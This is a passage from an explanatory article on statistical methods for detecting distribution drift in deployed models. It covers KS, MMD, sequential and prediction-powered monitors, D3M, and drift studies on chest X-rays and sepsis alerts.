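If half the clinic's patients used to be under 40 and 58% are now, $D$ is at least 0.08. For large samples, the 5% bound is about $1.36\sqrt{1/n + 1/m}$. With 1,000 patients in each sample, the bound is 0.061, so the test would raise an alert.

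Because the shares accumulate, many small changes in the same direction add up, so the test works well for detecting that a whole population has become younger or older. It is weak at the extremes. If patients over 90 go from 1% of the total to 3%, the gap is only two points and the test raises no alert, even though a wrong dose may be most dangerous for these patients. The test also ignores how far patients move along the age scale. Moving a tenth of them from their twenties to their thirties opens a ten-point gap, and so does moving them to their eighties. If the clinic records only age bands, the standard bound no longer applies, because the right bound then depends on the baseline shares, as Potgieter and colleagues point out.

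Both tests check one variable at a time, so they can miss a change in how two variables are related. Suppose half of the questions are in Spanish and half in English, and half the questions in each language concern children. If every Spanish question later concerns children and no English question does, the overall share of each language and topic stays the same, and separate tests of language and topic would not detect the change.

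Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, can find such a change because it compares whole cases. It needs a kernel, a function $k$ that scores how similar two cases are. A common choice is

$$k(x, y) = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x - y\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

which is 1 for identical cases and close to 0 for very different ones. For text, the developer first uses a language model to turn each message into a list of numbers, arranged so that messages with similar meanings get similar lists. Then

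$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are baseline messages and $y$ and $y'$ are current ones. If the average similarity is 0.60 within the baseline, 0.62 within the current messages and 0.55 between the two groups, the squared MMD is $0.60 + 0.62 - 1.10 = 0.12$. If the two groups came from the same distribution, the terms would cancel except for noise.

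MMD has no simple table of bounds, so the usual method is a permutation test, which mixes the two samples together, splits them at random many times, and counts how often a random split gives a value at least as large as the original. For two days of 2,000 messages each, this means comparing about 8 million pairs. The result also depends on $\sigma$, which sets how close two messages must be to count as similar. If $\sigma$ is too small, every message resembles only itself, and if it is too large, all messages look alike. MMD will also miss any difference that the lists of numbers leave out. For example, if a model gives nearly the same list to "5 ml" and "50 ml", MMD would miss a change in the doses patients ask about.

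### The cost of looking every day

Everything so far concerns a single test. A monitor runs many. If the clinic tests 20 measures a day, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, a month without any drift should still bring

$$20 \times 30 \times 0.05 = 30$$

false alarms. If the tests are independent, only 36% of days will pass without one.

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error among all the tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm in the month below 5%, the clinic would run each of its 600 tests at $0.05/600$, or about 0.008%. This works whether or not the measures are related to each other, but it makes real drift much harder to detect. If a one-sided test at 5% would catch a drift on 80% of days, the same test at the corrected level would catch it on 10% of days, so the average wait for an alert would grow from about one day to about ten. Restoring the 80% detection rate would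 take 3.4 times as many cases in each test.

The clinic could instead correct for the 20 measures but not for the 30 days. It would then catch the drift on 37% of days and expect 1.5 false alarms a month, which many developers would accept. Ba recommends the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which is more lenient when several measures have moved at once. It ranks the measures from most to least surprising and tests the first at the 0.25% level, the second at 0.5%, and so on up to 5%. It then flags the last measure that passes and every measure ranked above it. For independent measures, this limits the expected share of alerts that are false. When nothing has drifted, every alert is false, so the procedure still raises false alarms on about one or two days a month.

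Bonferroni has another weakness for a service with no planned end date, because the developer has to know in advance how many tests there will be. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, consider ways to divide a fixed error allowance among an unlimited number of tests. If the total allowance is 5% and each day's share is half the previous day's, the share for day 30 is about one in 20 billion. They found that with this schedule the confidence limits stopped narrowing however much data came in. A slower schedule avoids this but still wastes detection power. When a monitor tests all the data collected so far, the tests on days 29 and 30 use almost the same data, but Bonferroni still gives each a separate share of the allowance.

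### Tests that allow constant looking

Sequential tests avoid paying for each look, and a bet explains how. Suppose the clinic can tolerate a failure rate of 3%. A gambler starts with $1 and plays one round for each reply that a nurse labels. A failed reply doubles the gambler's money, and a good one costs about 3% of it. If the true rate is 3%, the game is fair:

$$0.03 \times 2 + 0.97 \times 0.969 \approx 1$$

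If the rate is lower, the gambler loses money on average. In either case, Ville's inequality says that the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is at most one in 20, however long the game goes on. The clinic can therefore check the gambler's money after every reply and send an alert if it reaches $20, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole life of the monitor. If the failure rate has risen to 6%, the money reaches $20 after roughly 250 to 300 labelled replies on average.

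More generally, if $L_i$ is the loss on case $i$ and $r$ the tolerated average, the gambler's money after $t$ cases is

$$M_t = \prod_{i=1}^{t}\bigl(1 + \lambda_i(L_i - r)\bigr)$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the size of the bet, fixed before anyone sees case $i$. By playing this game against every possible value of $r$ at once, a developer gets a lower confidence limit on the true rate, namely the smallest value against which the gambler has not yet won. That limit stays valid at every look.

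Podkopaev and Ramdas turn such limits into a monitor for harmful drift. They estimate the model's risk, meaning its average loss, on a labelled baseline sample and take an upper confidence limit $U_0$. As labels arrive from live use, they keep updating a lower limit $L_t$ on the current risk. The monitor raises an alert when

$$L_t > U_0 + \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is an increase that the developer has decided to tolerate. If each limit has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. Changes in the inputs that don't make the model worse leave the monitor quiet. When they gave corrupted images to a network that had learned from clean handwritten digits, only moving the digit within the image consistently harmed it, although a person would probably mind that less than blur or a zigzag line across the picture.

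The rule allows for uncertainty in both the baseline error and the current error, so it can miss some increases that exceed the tolerance. In one of the paper's experiments, 1,000 baseline cases left a margin of about 2.5 points for uncertainty, and the tolerance was 5 points. With a baseline error of 10%, such a monitor would alert only if the lower confidence bound on the current error exceeded 17.5%. An error of 16% already breaks the tolerance, but the monitor would probably never report it. More live labels wouldn't help, because only a larger baseline sample would reduce the 2.5-point margin.

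The guarantee assumes that the loss has fixed limits. A pass/fail score meets this condition, but the cost of a lawsuit does not, because one enormous case could change the average by any amount. The guarantee also assumes that cases are independent and that some of them get correct labels, though the labels may come late. Late labels delay alerts but do not cause false alarms. For example, a bank that learns about defaults after 12 months can have a valid monitor, but it will measure how good the model was a year earlier.

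The guarantee still holds if the data keep drifting, but the limit then applies to the average risk since monitoring began, which dilutes recent changes as it did for the fairness monitors. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a remedy from the 1970s, starting a new test at every step and alerting the developer when any test raises an alarm. The guarantee is then weaker, because instead of limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 5%, tests at level $\delta$ ensure only an average of at least $1/\delta$ steps before one. At 5% that is 20 days of daily checks, so a developer who wants no more than about one false alarm a year has to run each test at about 0.27%. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that, for a method of this kind, the expected delay before an alert is shorter when risk increases more.

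### Getting more from a few labels

Labels are the scarce ingredient in all of this. The clinic's nurses can read 200 replies a week, while the judge model grades all 14,000. Prediction-powered methods use the judge for quantity and the nurses to correct it:

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(Y_j - J_j)$$

Here $J$ is 1 if the judge fails a reply, $Y$ is 1 if a nurse does, $N$ is the number of replies the judge has graded and $n$ is the number the nurses have also labelled. Suppose the judge fails 5% of the week's replies. In the nurses' random sample of 200, the judge failed ten, and the nurses agreed on six of those and failed no others. The correction is $-4/200$, or minus two percentage points, so the estimated failure rate is 3%.

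This is much safer than trusting the judge alone. If the vendor updates the judge and it becomes twice as strict, the nurses' next sample will show the larger disagreement and the correction will grow to match. But the gain in precision can be small. In the example, the standard error is 1.0 points, compared with 1.2 points for the nurses' labels alone. If the judge and the nurses disagreed on 5% of replies instead of 2%, the standard error would be about 1.6 points. So when a failure occurs in only 3% of replies, adding a judge that is right 95% of the time makes this estimate less precise than using the nurses' labels alone.

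The same kind of sequential test can use this estimate. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* does this by combining a few labels with many predictions. *Prediction-Powered E-Values* (2025) applies the idea to a model that predicts which trees grow on a piece of land. One version also raises the chance of labeling the cases where a label should help most.

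glide's *Monitoring a deployed system for drift*, a tutorial for a Python package, compares a sequential monitor with the habit of computing a fresh confidence interval every week. Its simulated chatbot makes things up in 28% of conversations, and the bound is 30%. Each week a judge model grades 100 conversations and people label 20 of them. Over 50 weeks without drift, the weekly intervals raised four false alarms and the sequential monitor raised none.

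In a second simulation, the rate at which the chatbot made things up began to climb after week 15. The monitor sent its alert in week 38, 20 weeks after the rate had passed 30%. By then the chatbot was making things up in about 55% of conversations, but the monitor tracks the average since launch, which was only about 36%. It was this slow even at the tutorial's setting of 70% confidence, which allows up to a 30% chance of a false alarm over the monitor's lifetime, and it would have been slower at 95%. The weekly intervals were no better a guide, since their first alarm came in week 10, before the rate had changed.

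The correction depends on how the clinic picks the replies for the nurses. If they read only replies that the judge marked as failures, they will find those it wrongly failed but none that it wrongly passed, and the estimate will be too low. The estimate will also be too low if the nurses skip long conversations, or if patients can refuse to let anyone read theirs and the ones who refuse have more serious problems.

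### WATCH and weighted conformal tests

Another family of sequential tests uses rankings. The developer gives every case a strangeness score, such as the difference between the model's prediction and the right answer. If nothing has changed, the newest case is equally likely to take any rank among the cases so far, and about one in 20 will land in the strangest 5%. A conformal test martingale tracks the money of an imaginary gambler who bets that this pattern will fail. If new cases keep ranking among the strangest, the gambler's money grows. Ville's inequality limits false alarms as before.

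The exact condition is exchangeability, which means that the order in which cases arrive carries no information. No clinic's messages satisfy it for long, because questions change with the seasons, so a monitor that runs for years has a good chance of rejecting exchangeability because of changes that don't matter. Podkopaev and Ramdas raise this objection to the method, noting that it may react to any departure from the baseline, harmful or not, and that its results depend heavily on the choice of score.

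*WATCH* (2025) addresses the problem by using weighted conformal martingales, which aim to adapt to mild shifts, detect severe ones quickly and help find the cause. Suppose infant questions rise from 5% of the total to 15%. The monitor can count each earlier infant question three times and every other earlier question about 0.9 times, so that it ranks the newest case against a baseline with the new mix. If the assistant handles infant questions as well as it always did, the ranks look normal again and the monitor sends no alert. If cases still rank as too strange after the reweighting, the new mix of questions can't be the explanation, and the developer should suspect that the right answers have changed.

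The weights usually come from an estimate of how the inputs have shifted, and errors in that estimate can hide drift or make it appear where there is none. Weighting also doesn't help with entirely new kinds of input. If no parent asked about infants in the baseline period, there are no earlier cases to weight more heavily.

### What no label-free monitor can notice

PSI, Kolmogorov–Smirnov and MMD can run without labels, and so can conformal tests if the strangeness score uses only the question and the reply. Without labels, all of these methods share a limit that better statistics can't remove.

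In the earlier example, the clinic's laboratory stopped requiring patients to fast before a cholesterol test. The monitor would receive the same data the following week whether or not the laboratory had dropped the rule. Patients haven't heard about any change, so they send the same questions. The assistant hasn't changed either, so it sends the same replies with the same confidence. A judge working from the old list gives the same verdicts, and a probe inside the model reads the same activations. The monitor must therefore behave the same way in both cases, so if it sends an alert when the rule has changed, it would also have sent one if nothing had happened.

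The same argument holds when chance plays a part. Let $R$ be everything the monitor reads. If $R$ has the same distribution before and after the change, then for any rule at all,

$$P(\text{alert} \mid \text{answers changed}) = P(\text{alert} \mid \text{nothing changed})$$

For this drift, a monitor's detection rate equals its false-alarm rate. A monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate flags the drift 5% of the time, which is no better than raising alarms at random. More data doesn't help, and neither does a more capable judge with the same information.

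*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), which tests proxies for systems that make risk decisions, credits this point to work by Žliobaitė in 2010. Its own proxies responded most strongly to changes in the inputs, so developers who read such scores as measures of accuracy may be misled. Methods that learn to estimate a model's error from unlabelled data avoid this limit only by assuming that the link between inputs and right answers has stayed the same, or has changed in a way that can be detected in that data.

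Such a change often leaves a trace in the inputs. Patients may hear about the new rule and start to ask whether it is true. An input monitor might then send an alert, but the size of its signal would depend on how many patients had asked, not on how many had received wrong advice. Complaints from patients who skipped breakfast unnecessarily would be better evidence, as would grades from a judge that looks up the laboratory's current instructions before grading a reply. The argument doesn't apply to either, because both add information about the right answer, which makes them a kind of label.

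The clinic may not need many labels of this sort. If one question in 100 is about fasting, a random sample of 200 replies has an 87% chance of including at least one. A nurse who knows about the new rule could settle the matter in an afternoon by reading twenty replies chosen because they mention fasting.

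## Experiments with artificial drift

Statistical guarantees hold only when their assumptions are met, so researchers also test monitors by creating artificial drift. For example, they add ten years to every age in the data, blur X-rays, or train a model on young patients and then test it on old ones. Because they know which case the drift starts with, they can count false alarms and measure how long the monitor takes to detect the change. They also have the correct answers, so they can check whether the model got worse. When a system drifts in use, its developer seldom knows when the drift began or how much harm it did.

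The choice of drift strongly affects the results. If every change in a test lowers the model's accuracy, a monitor that reacts to any change gets a perfect score. A fair test also needs stretches with no change, and changes that leave the model as accurate as before.

### Thirty days in which nothing changed

In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, a workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICLR, Singh (2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring without drift. Singh used about 30,000 census records with 14 features, such as age and education. Each day's batch was a random sample from the same records as the baseline, so every alert was false. The table shows the average number of days with a false alert for four of the five detectors. "Classifier" is a small model trained to tell the day's records from the baseline. It triggers an alert if it does clearly better than guessing.

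| Cases per day | PSI | Classifier | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 29 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 150 | 12.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 200 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 300 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 |

PSI, with the usual threshold of 0.2, gave too many false alarms to be useful below about 200 cases a day, but was steady above that. The chi-squared formula explains only part of this. If any one of the 14 features can trigger the alert and the baseline is large, the formula predicts a false alarm nearly every day with 50 cases, as Singh found. With 100 cases, it predicts about seven false alarms in 30 days, but Singh found 29. Sparse bins probably explain the extra alarms, since most people in these records have no capital gains and many countries of birth are rare. A dataset with more rare categories might need well over 200 cases a day.

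Singh also increased people's ages in the data by 5 to 20 years, phasing in the change over ten days. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raised an alert on up to 90% of the days with drift, and the classifier on up to 46%. MMD detected almost nothing at its default settings, so its few false alarms are not evidence that it works well.

Singh concludes that a Bonferroni correction substantially reduces false alarms and lowers the detection rate, but the paper's tables list the same number of false alarms with and without the correction. The uncorrected Kolmogorov–Smirnov counts are also suspiciously low. Fourteen independent tests at the 5% level should produce a false alarm on about 15 days in 30, and Singh counted fewer than one. Perhaps the software had already applied a correction in both versions. I'd trust this experiment's results on PSI, but not its estimate of how much a correction helps.

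### Detectors that use errors and detectors that use only data

*Are Concept Drift Detectors Reliable Alarming Systems?* (Poenaru-Olaru, Cruz and colleagues, 2022), an older study led from Delft University of Technology, compared two groups of detectors. Five, including DDM and ADWIN, follow a model's error rate and therefore need labels. The other group consisted of 16 versions of detectors that compare only the data. The researchers generated ten versions of each of three kinds of data stream and planted a drift after the second test batch.

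ADWIN caught every sudden drift in the batch where it began, with no false alarms, for all five classifiers it monitored. DDM missed every one. On a stream with three numerical features, most of the data-only detectors also found the drift immediately, but they falsely flagged 10% to 40% of the earlier batches. They did much worse on a stream of loan applications that mixed numbers with categories, where 12 of the 16 missed the drift in at least six of the stream's ten versions. The researchers suspect this happened because their data preparation turned each category into a column of mostly zeros.

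Error-rate detectors, which use labels, also performed poorly in some tests. When the drift was spread over 10,000 cases or more, their false-alarm rate rose as high as 100%. These false-alarm rates are rough, because each version of a stream had only two batches before the drift. When one class outnumbered the other by two to one, ADWIN's average delay rose from zero to at least 72% of the test stream.

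### D3M and disagreement between versions of a model

ADWIN needs the label for each case immediately, so it can't be used with a model that predicts who will die within two weeks. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui et al., 2025) introduces D3M, a monitor that needs no labels after deployment and aims to ignore harmless changes. It relies on disagreement between slightly different versions of one model. The versions should mostly agree about a new kind of patient if the training data determine the right answer. Otherwise they will give different answers, and the deployed model is more likely to be wrong.

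D3M starts by training the model with a Bayesian last layer. An ordinary classifier's last layer gives each possible answer one score, whereas a Bayesian layer gives each answer a bell curve of possible scores. A wider curve means more uncertainty about the score. The deployed model makes its predictions by averaging over these curves.

Next comes calibration on normal cases that the model did not see in training. D3M takes a batch of $m$ cases and draws 5,000 alternative sets of predictions from the curves. For each alternative $k$, it counts how often the answer $\hat{y}_i^{(k)}$ differs from the deployed answer $\bar{y}_i$, and it keeps only the largest disagreement:

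$$\phi = \max_k \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\left\{\hat{y}_i^{(k)} \neq \bar{y}_i\right\}$$

Repeating this for 1,000 batches shows how large the largest disagreement gets when nothing is wrong.

Once the model is in use, D3M computes the same number for each new batch and sends an alert if that number reaches a high quantile of the stored values (90% in the benchmark tests). For example, if 900 of the 1,000 calibration batches had a largest disagreement below 12 patients in 50, a new batch with a largest disagreement of 15 would trigger an alert. The monitor does not need the training data at this stage, which helps hospitals that may not keep patients' records on every machine.

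Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three public datasets in which the drift was known to make the model worse. They trained a heart disease model on data from patients in Cleveland and Hungary, then gave it data from patients in Switzerland and Long Beach. A model that classified photographs of animals and vehicles received new pictures that other researchers had collected to resemble the old ones as closely as possible. A model that detected cancer in tissue slides received slides from a hospital that was not in the training data. The table gives the detection rate by batch size, averaged over ten runs.

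| Dataset | 10 cases | 20 cases | 50 cases | 100 cases | 200 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 38% | 25% | 69% | 93% | 99% |
| Photographs | 40% | 45% | 74% | 91% | 99% |
| Tissue slides | 89% | 93% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

Results varied widely between runs when batches were small. The standard deviation for 50 heart patients was 33 points, so two hospitals following the same procedure might end up with one good monitor and one nearly useless one.

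The false-alarm rate on normal data was below 10% in every run behind these figures, partly because the researchers discarded runs with a higher rate and continued until they had ten that passed. A developer could do the same with labelled or unlabelled normal data. The choice of settings is a bigger problem, because the researchers picked those with the highest detection rate on drifted data. A developer can't do that for an unknown drift, so the rates in the table are probably optimistic.

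The three datasets also provide little evidence of how detectors respond to harmless change. With 50 heart patients, a simple classifier trained to tell old data from new had a detection rate of 98%, compared with 69% for D3M. The classifier would presumably have reacted just as strongly if the new patients had been easy to diagnose. On the photographs, where the change was subtle, its detection rate was 4%, compared with 74% for D3M.

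Two experiments, one for each kind of change, used records from more than 200,000 patients at seven hospitals and a model that predicted death within 14 days. In the first, the model was trained on earlier patients and then given those admitted in each half-year from 2018 to 2021. Its performance hardly fell, and D3M's false-alarm rate stayed low against a target of 5%, while other methods raised more alerts. In the second, the model was trained only on patients aged 18 to 52, of whom 0.8% died, and then given a growing share of patients over 85, of whom 7.8% died. Its performance clearly fell. All the methods flagged the change, and D3M detected it about as well as the best of the others. The paper plots these rates without listing them. The result over time is more impressive, since almost any monitor should notice such a large change in patients' ages.

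D3M can miss harmful drift when the right answers change, however much data it has, because the proof that disagreement indicates harm assumes that those answers stay the same. It therefore cannot be relied on to notice that a laboratory has dropped its fasting rule. It can also fail when the model was poor to begin with. If the alternative versions of the model already disagree more on normal cases than on the new ones, D3M's detection rate is at most about equal to its false-alarm rate, however large the batch.

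*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to large pretrained models for tables, which read labelled examples as part of their input instead of training on them. Its monitor, CALD, briefly retrains the last part of the model to contradict its own answers on the new batch while still getting a labelled set of normal cases right. If the new batch resembles the normal cases, these two aims conflict and the error on the labelled set stays high. An unusually low error therefore signals drift. On 14 datasets, CALD matched or beat 15 other methods on harmful drift and had the best balance on harmless drift. The proof for CALD covers only extreme drift, and the condition it requires failed on all ten datasets where the researchers checked it. The main comparison also used learning rates chosen with the help of known drifted data, as D3M's settings were.

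### Estimating errors with a second model

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) builds on Podkopaev and Ramdas's monitor, which tracks a model's errors as labels arrive. The paper's version works without labels by using a second model to estimate, from the inputs alone, how wrong the first model is likely to be.

Such estimates are poor, and in the team's experiments they explained less than 30% of the variation in the true errors on most datasets. They can still separate bad cases from good ones, so the method uses them only to sort cases into "probably high error" and the rest. The developer uses labelled data to choose two cut-offs, one for the true error and one for the estimate. The search keeps pairs of cut-offs for which at most 20% of the flagged cases are wrongly flagged, then picks the pair that catches the most cases with a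 truly high error.

Suppose that out of every 100 labelled cases, the second model flags 10, of which 8 really have high errors and 2 are mistakes. In live use, it begins to flag 20 out of every 100. If no more than 2 of those are mistakes, at least 18 have high errors, compared with the 8 it caught before. The monitor sends an alert when the difference is too large to be due to chance, using the same kind of always-valid limits as Podkopaev and Ramdas.

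To create harmful drift, the researchers hid part of the data during training. For example, they removed 80% of the records above the median of one feature, trained a model on what was left, and gradually put the missing records back. Four datasets, on house prices, bicycle hire, credit and health, gave more than 7,000 such shifts. A shift counted as harmful if the same test would have raised an alert with the true errors, and about 41% did. The monitor detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alerts were false. Simply averaging the estimated errors detected 67%, with 41% of alerts false. (These last figures are shares of alerts, so they aren't comparable with D3M's false-alarm rate, which is a share of checks on normal data.)

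A harder test used US census records. The team trained a model in each state to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then switched it to people from other states and years. Only 1.9% of alerts were false, but the monitor caught just 48% of the harmful switches. Its alerts came after about 430 people on average. Averaging the estimated errors instead caught 1% of the harmful switches.

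Amoukou and colleagues also ran Detectron, an earlier disagreement method that trains new models on every batch. In the D3M experiments, Detectron had a detection rate of at least 96% on the tissue slides. On health data with no drift yet, Amoukou and colleagues found that it raised an alert in 1,493 of 1,700 batches of 1,000 people. With the largest batches, after drift had begun, Detectron detected 98% of harmful shifts, but 60% of its alerts were false. The new method detected 74% of harmful shifts, and 4% of its alerts were false. One of the D3M researchers had helped develop Detectron, whereas Amoukou and colleagues were testing a rival's method, so some of the difference may come from how carefully each team set it up. Still, Detectron's high detection rate in the D3M experiments came from datasets where all drift was harmful.

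The guarantee against false alarms requires that mistaken flags don't become more common after release. This condition held in only about half of the experiments, though where it failed, the increase was usually less than one percentage point. Like D3M, the method can't be relied on to detect drift when only the right answers change.

### Detectable, relevant and harmful

*Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, October 2026) separates three questions about a change in chest X-rays: whether a test can detect it, whether it affects anything the classifier uses for its answers, and whether it worsens a particular measure of performance.

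They took two public networks that look for signs of disease in X-rays. Each network converts an image into 1,024 numbers, called its representation, and a final layer turns these into scores for each finding. The final layer ignores many changes in the representation. In a network with only two numbers, for instance, the score might depend on the difference between them. Adding 5 to both would change the description of every image without changing any score. In general, if $h$ is the representation and the scores are $Wh + b$, then any change $\delta$ for which $W\delta = 0$ has no effect:

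$$W(h + \delta) + b = Wh + b$$

The researchers found the direction in which the representations of normal images varied most, removed the part that affects the scores, and added the remainder to every image's representation. They did this at three sizes in both networks. No score moved by more than about $4 \times 10^{-14}$, which is a rounding error. A monitor that applied MMD to the representation raised an alert in all six interventions, while the same test applied to the scores raised none.

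Both monitors behaved correctly. The representation had changed by amounts within the range that ordinary image changes produce, but no patient would have received a different result.

For a less contrived test, the team altered the images in ten ways, including brightness, blur, rotation and a blank patch in the middle, at three strengths each. Across the two networks, the representation monitor raised an alert for 97% of these 30 conditions and the score monitor for 52%. The team then repeated the tests with two networks of different designs.

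| Change | Original pair, representation | Original pair, scores | Second pair, representation | Second pair, scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 60 | 4 of 60 | 1 of 60 | 4 of 60 |
| Scores left as they were | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Altered images | 58 of 60 | 31 of 60 | 57 of 60 | 36 of 60 |

The representation monitor is more sensitive than the score monitor to only some kinds of drift. When the researchers deliberately shifted the second pair's scores, the score monitor caught all four of the larger shifts and the representation monitor caught none. With the original pair, the representation monitor summarised the 1,024 numbers as 64, so it also produced no alerts for a change that fell entirely outside those 64.

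How much harm the drift did, and which monitor reading best predicted it, depended on how harm was measured. The main measure was the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the truth. The team tested whether a monitor's reading could predict how much this score would worsen when neither the kind of image change nor the network had been used to fit the prediction. The shift in the average predicted probability did best, with a typical error of 0.007, compared with 0.015 for always guessing the average harm. The readings from the representation were no better than that guess. They were better at predicting how much a network would lose its ability to rank sick patients above healthy ones, while the shift in average probability did worse than guessing. Calibration error, another measure, improved in 22 of the 60 cases.

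The original two networks were weak, with average AUCs of 0.733 and 0.714, where AUC is the chance that a network ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one. The study's plan required at least 0.75 but had no rule for what to do if both networks failed, and the researchers disclose that they kept them after seeing the figures. The result with unchanged scores follows from algebra, so it doesn't depend on accuracy, but the findings about harm might well differ for a better network. The second pair reached 0.765 and 0.772, above a looser requirement of 0.70, but the altered images did them little harm, so they are not a strong test of harm prediction either.

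Badea and colleagues suggest that a developer should respond to an alert from the representation alone by checking scanner settings and image processing. Rolling back the model requires further evidence, such as a score change that predicts harm or labels that confirm it. They point to the COVID-19 study of real chest X-rays, in which monitors also detected a change but overall performance did not fall.

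### Whether real drift looks like this

Badea and colleagues describe their altered images as stress tests and do not claim that a new scanner or hospital would produce the same changes. Singh's artificial drift changed one of 14 features. Real drift may change many things at once, including the correct answers. None of the alterations to the X-rays changed the correct answers.

The Delft researchers also tested the detectors on two real datasets with a known date of change, and the results did not match those from the artificial streams. One dataset was a record of the Australian electricity market, where trading between states began on 2 May 1997. DDM, which had missed every sudden drift in the artificial streams, found the right week with three of the five classifiers and no false alarms. ADWIN found it with all five, even though one class outnumbered the other by about six to one that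 week. On artificial data, an imbalance of two to one had badly delayed ADWIN. The other dataset recorded flight delays, which follow a different pattern from Friday to Sunday. ADWIN caught the change on Friday with one classifier, after a false alarm on one of the two days before. Every other detector that caught the change had raised false alarms on both days. Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues doubt that their artificial data mimic real drift in unbalanced classes.

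Another approach is to recreate a change that has already happened, using labelled data. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, point out that this requires knowing the cause. Suppose a hospital's model starts receiving many patients whose recorded age is zero. If a maternity ward has opened, the developer should test the model on past records of newborns. If a software fault is writing zero in place of missing ages, the developer should put zeros into the records of adults and measure how far accuracy falls, which also gives an estimate of what fixing the fault would gain. In their experiments, which used real datasets with simulated faults, separating the two causes generally improved both estimates.

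## Tests on hospital and business data that really changed

COVID-19 changed hospitals' chest X-rays within weeks, and the date of the change is known. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) replayed 239,235 X-rays taken by an Ontario hospital group between 2016 and 2020 to find out whether a drift monitor would have raised an alert. Real events like this are a harder test than artificial drift because no researcher chose what would change. They are also harder to score because it may be unclear whether the change did any harm.

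### Chest X-rays before and after COVID-19

The model in the study looked for 14 findings, such as pneumonia. The monitor described each X-ray in two ways, as 512 numbers from a network that compresses images and as the model's own 14 scores. It used MMD to compare 500 X-rays from one 30-day period with 500 from an earlier period, with a 30-day gap between the two periods.

In March 2020, the lung shadows typical of COVID-19 became common, and fewer patients came in with other illnesses. The model's AUC, averaged over the 14 findings, stayed about the same. The monitor detected the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, though with a delay. Some delay is inevitable because the monitor uses 30-day periods, so ten days after a change, two-thirds of the period still predates it. When patient numbers fell, the researchers also had to extend the period until it contained 500 images.

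Kore and colleagues then simulated changes in the mix of patients by replacing part of a normal sample with X-rays from one group. With 4,000 images in each sample, the monitor detected the change when 5% of the sample was replaced with X-rays of patients aged 18 to 35. For patients over 65, it detected the change only when 30% was replaced. The researchers could not explain the difference, but it may be partly due to each group's starting share. Young adults were 6% of patients, so a 5% replacement nearly doubled their share, to 10.7%. People over 65 were already 62%, and a 30% replacement raised their share only to 73%.

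Sample size mattered just as much. With 4,000 images, the monitor detected an increase in men once images of men had replaced 40% of the sample. With 500 images, it missed the increase even at 50%, so if half the patients were men to begin with, it missed a rise to three-quarters. A large hospital group takes 4,000 chest X-rays in days, but a small one may need months.

### Was the alert a success or a false alarm?

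If the monitor is meant to detect harmful drift, its COVID-19 alert looks like a false alarm, because the AUC held steady. For the same reason, D3M, which is designed to ignore harmless change, raised few alerts on hospital admissions from 2018 to 2021. Kore and colleagues consider their alert a success, arguing that a hospital should know when its patients have changed and that a steady performance figure may be misleading.

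They argue that checking samples labelled by hand can miss the effect of a change in the patient mix. Suppose a model wrongly flags 8% of men and 20% of women, and nine in ten patients are men. Each month the hospital checks 90 men and 10 women and finds an overall rate of 9.2%. If the mix later changes to nine in ten women, the true rate rises to 18.8%, but the monthly check still gives 9.2% until someone changes the sample. An alert about the patient mix would prompt the hospital to update it.

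Another argument is that a program that produces labels automatically can drift too, and this applies to the study itself. Its labels came from a program that searched the radiologists' reports for the same 14 findings, which did not include COVID-19. The flat AUC therefore means that, judged by those labels, the model ranked patients about as well as before on the old findings. It doesn't mean that the model was equally useful to a doctor trying to identify patients with COVID-19.

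An average over 14 findings can also hide changes in some of them. In a simulated shift towards patients from one hospital site, the averaged scores moved by less than 3%, while scores for individual findings moved more. The individual scores were noisy, though, so setting a bound on each would cause more false alarms.

The alert was a good reason to label a fresh sample, but the available evidence didn't justify retraining the model or switching it off. The alert also had little practical value, because radiologists already knew about the pandemic and could see the change for themselves. An unannounced change of scanner settings would be a better test of whether such alerts are useful.

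### Sepsis alerts in 24 hospitals

The pandemic also affected the Epic Sepsis Model, which hospitals were using to score patients for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and to alert staff when the score was high. In April 2020 the University of Michigan paused the alerts after nurses reported too many of them. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later counted the alerts at Michigan and three other health systems. They found that daily alerts rose by 43% between the third week before the first COVID-19 case and the week that began 21 days after it, although the number of patients fell by 35%.

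| Week begins | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Alerts per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the eight weeks before | 10,194 | 921 | 9.0 |
| Day of first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9.4 |
| 7 days after | 8,593 | 911 | 10.6 |
| 14 days after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15.2 |
| 21 days after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 20.5 |
| 28 days after | 6,475 | 1,478 | 22.8 |

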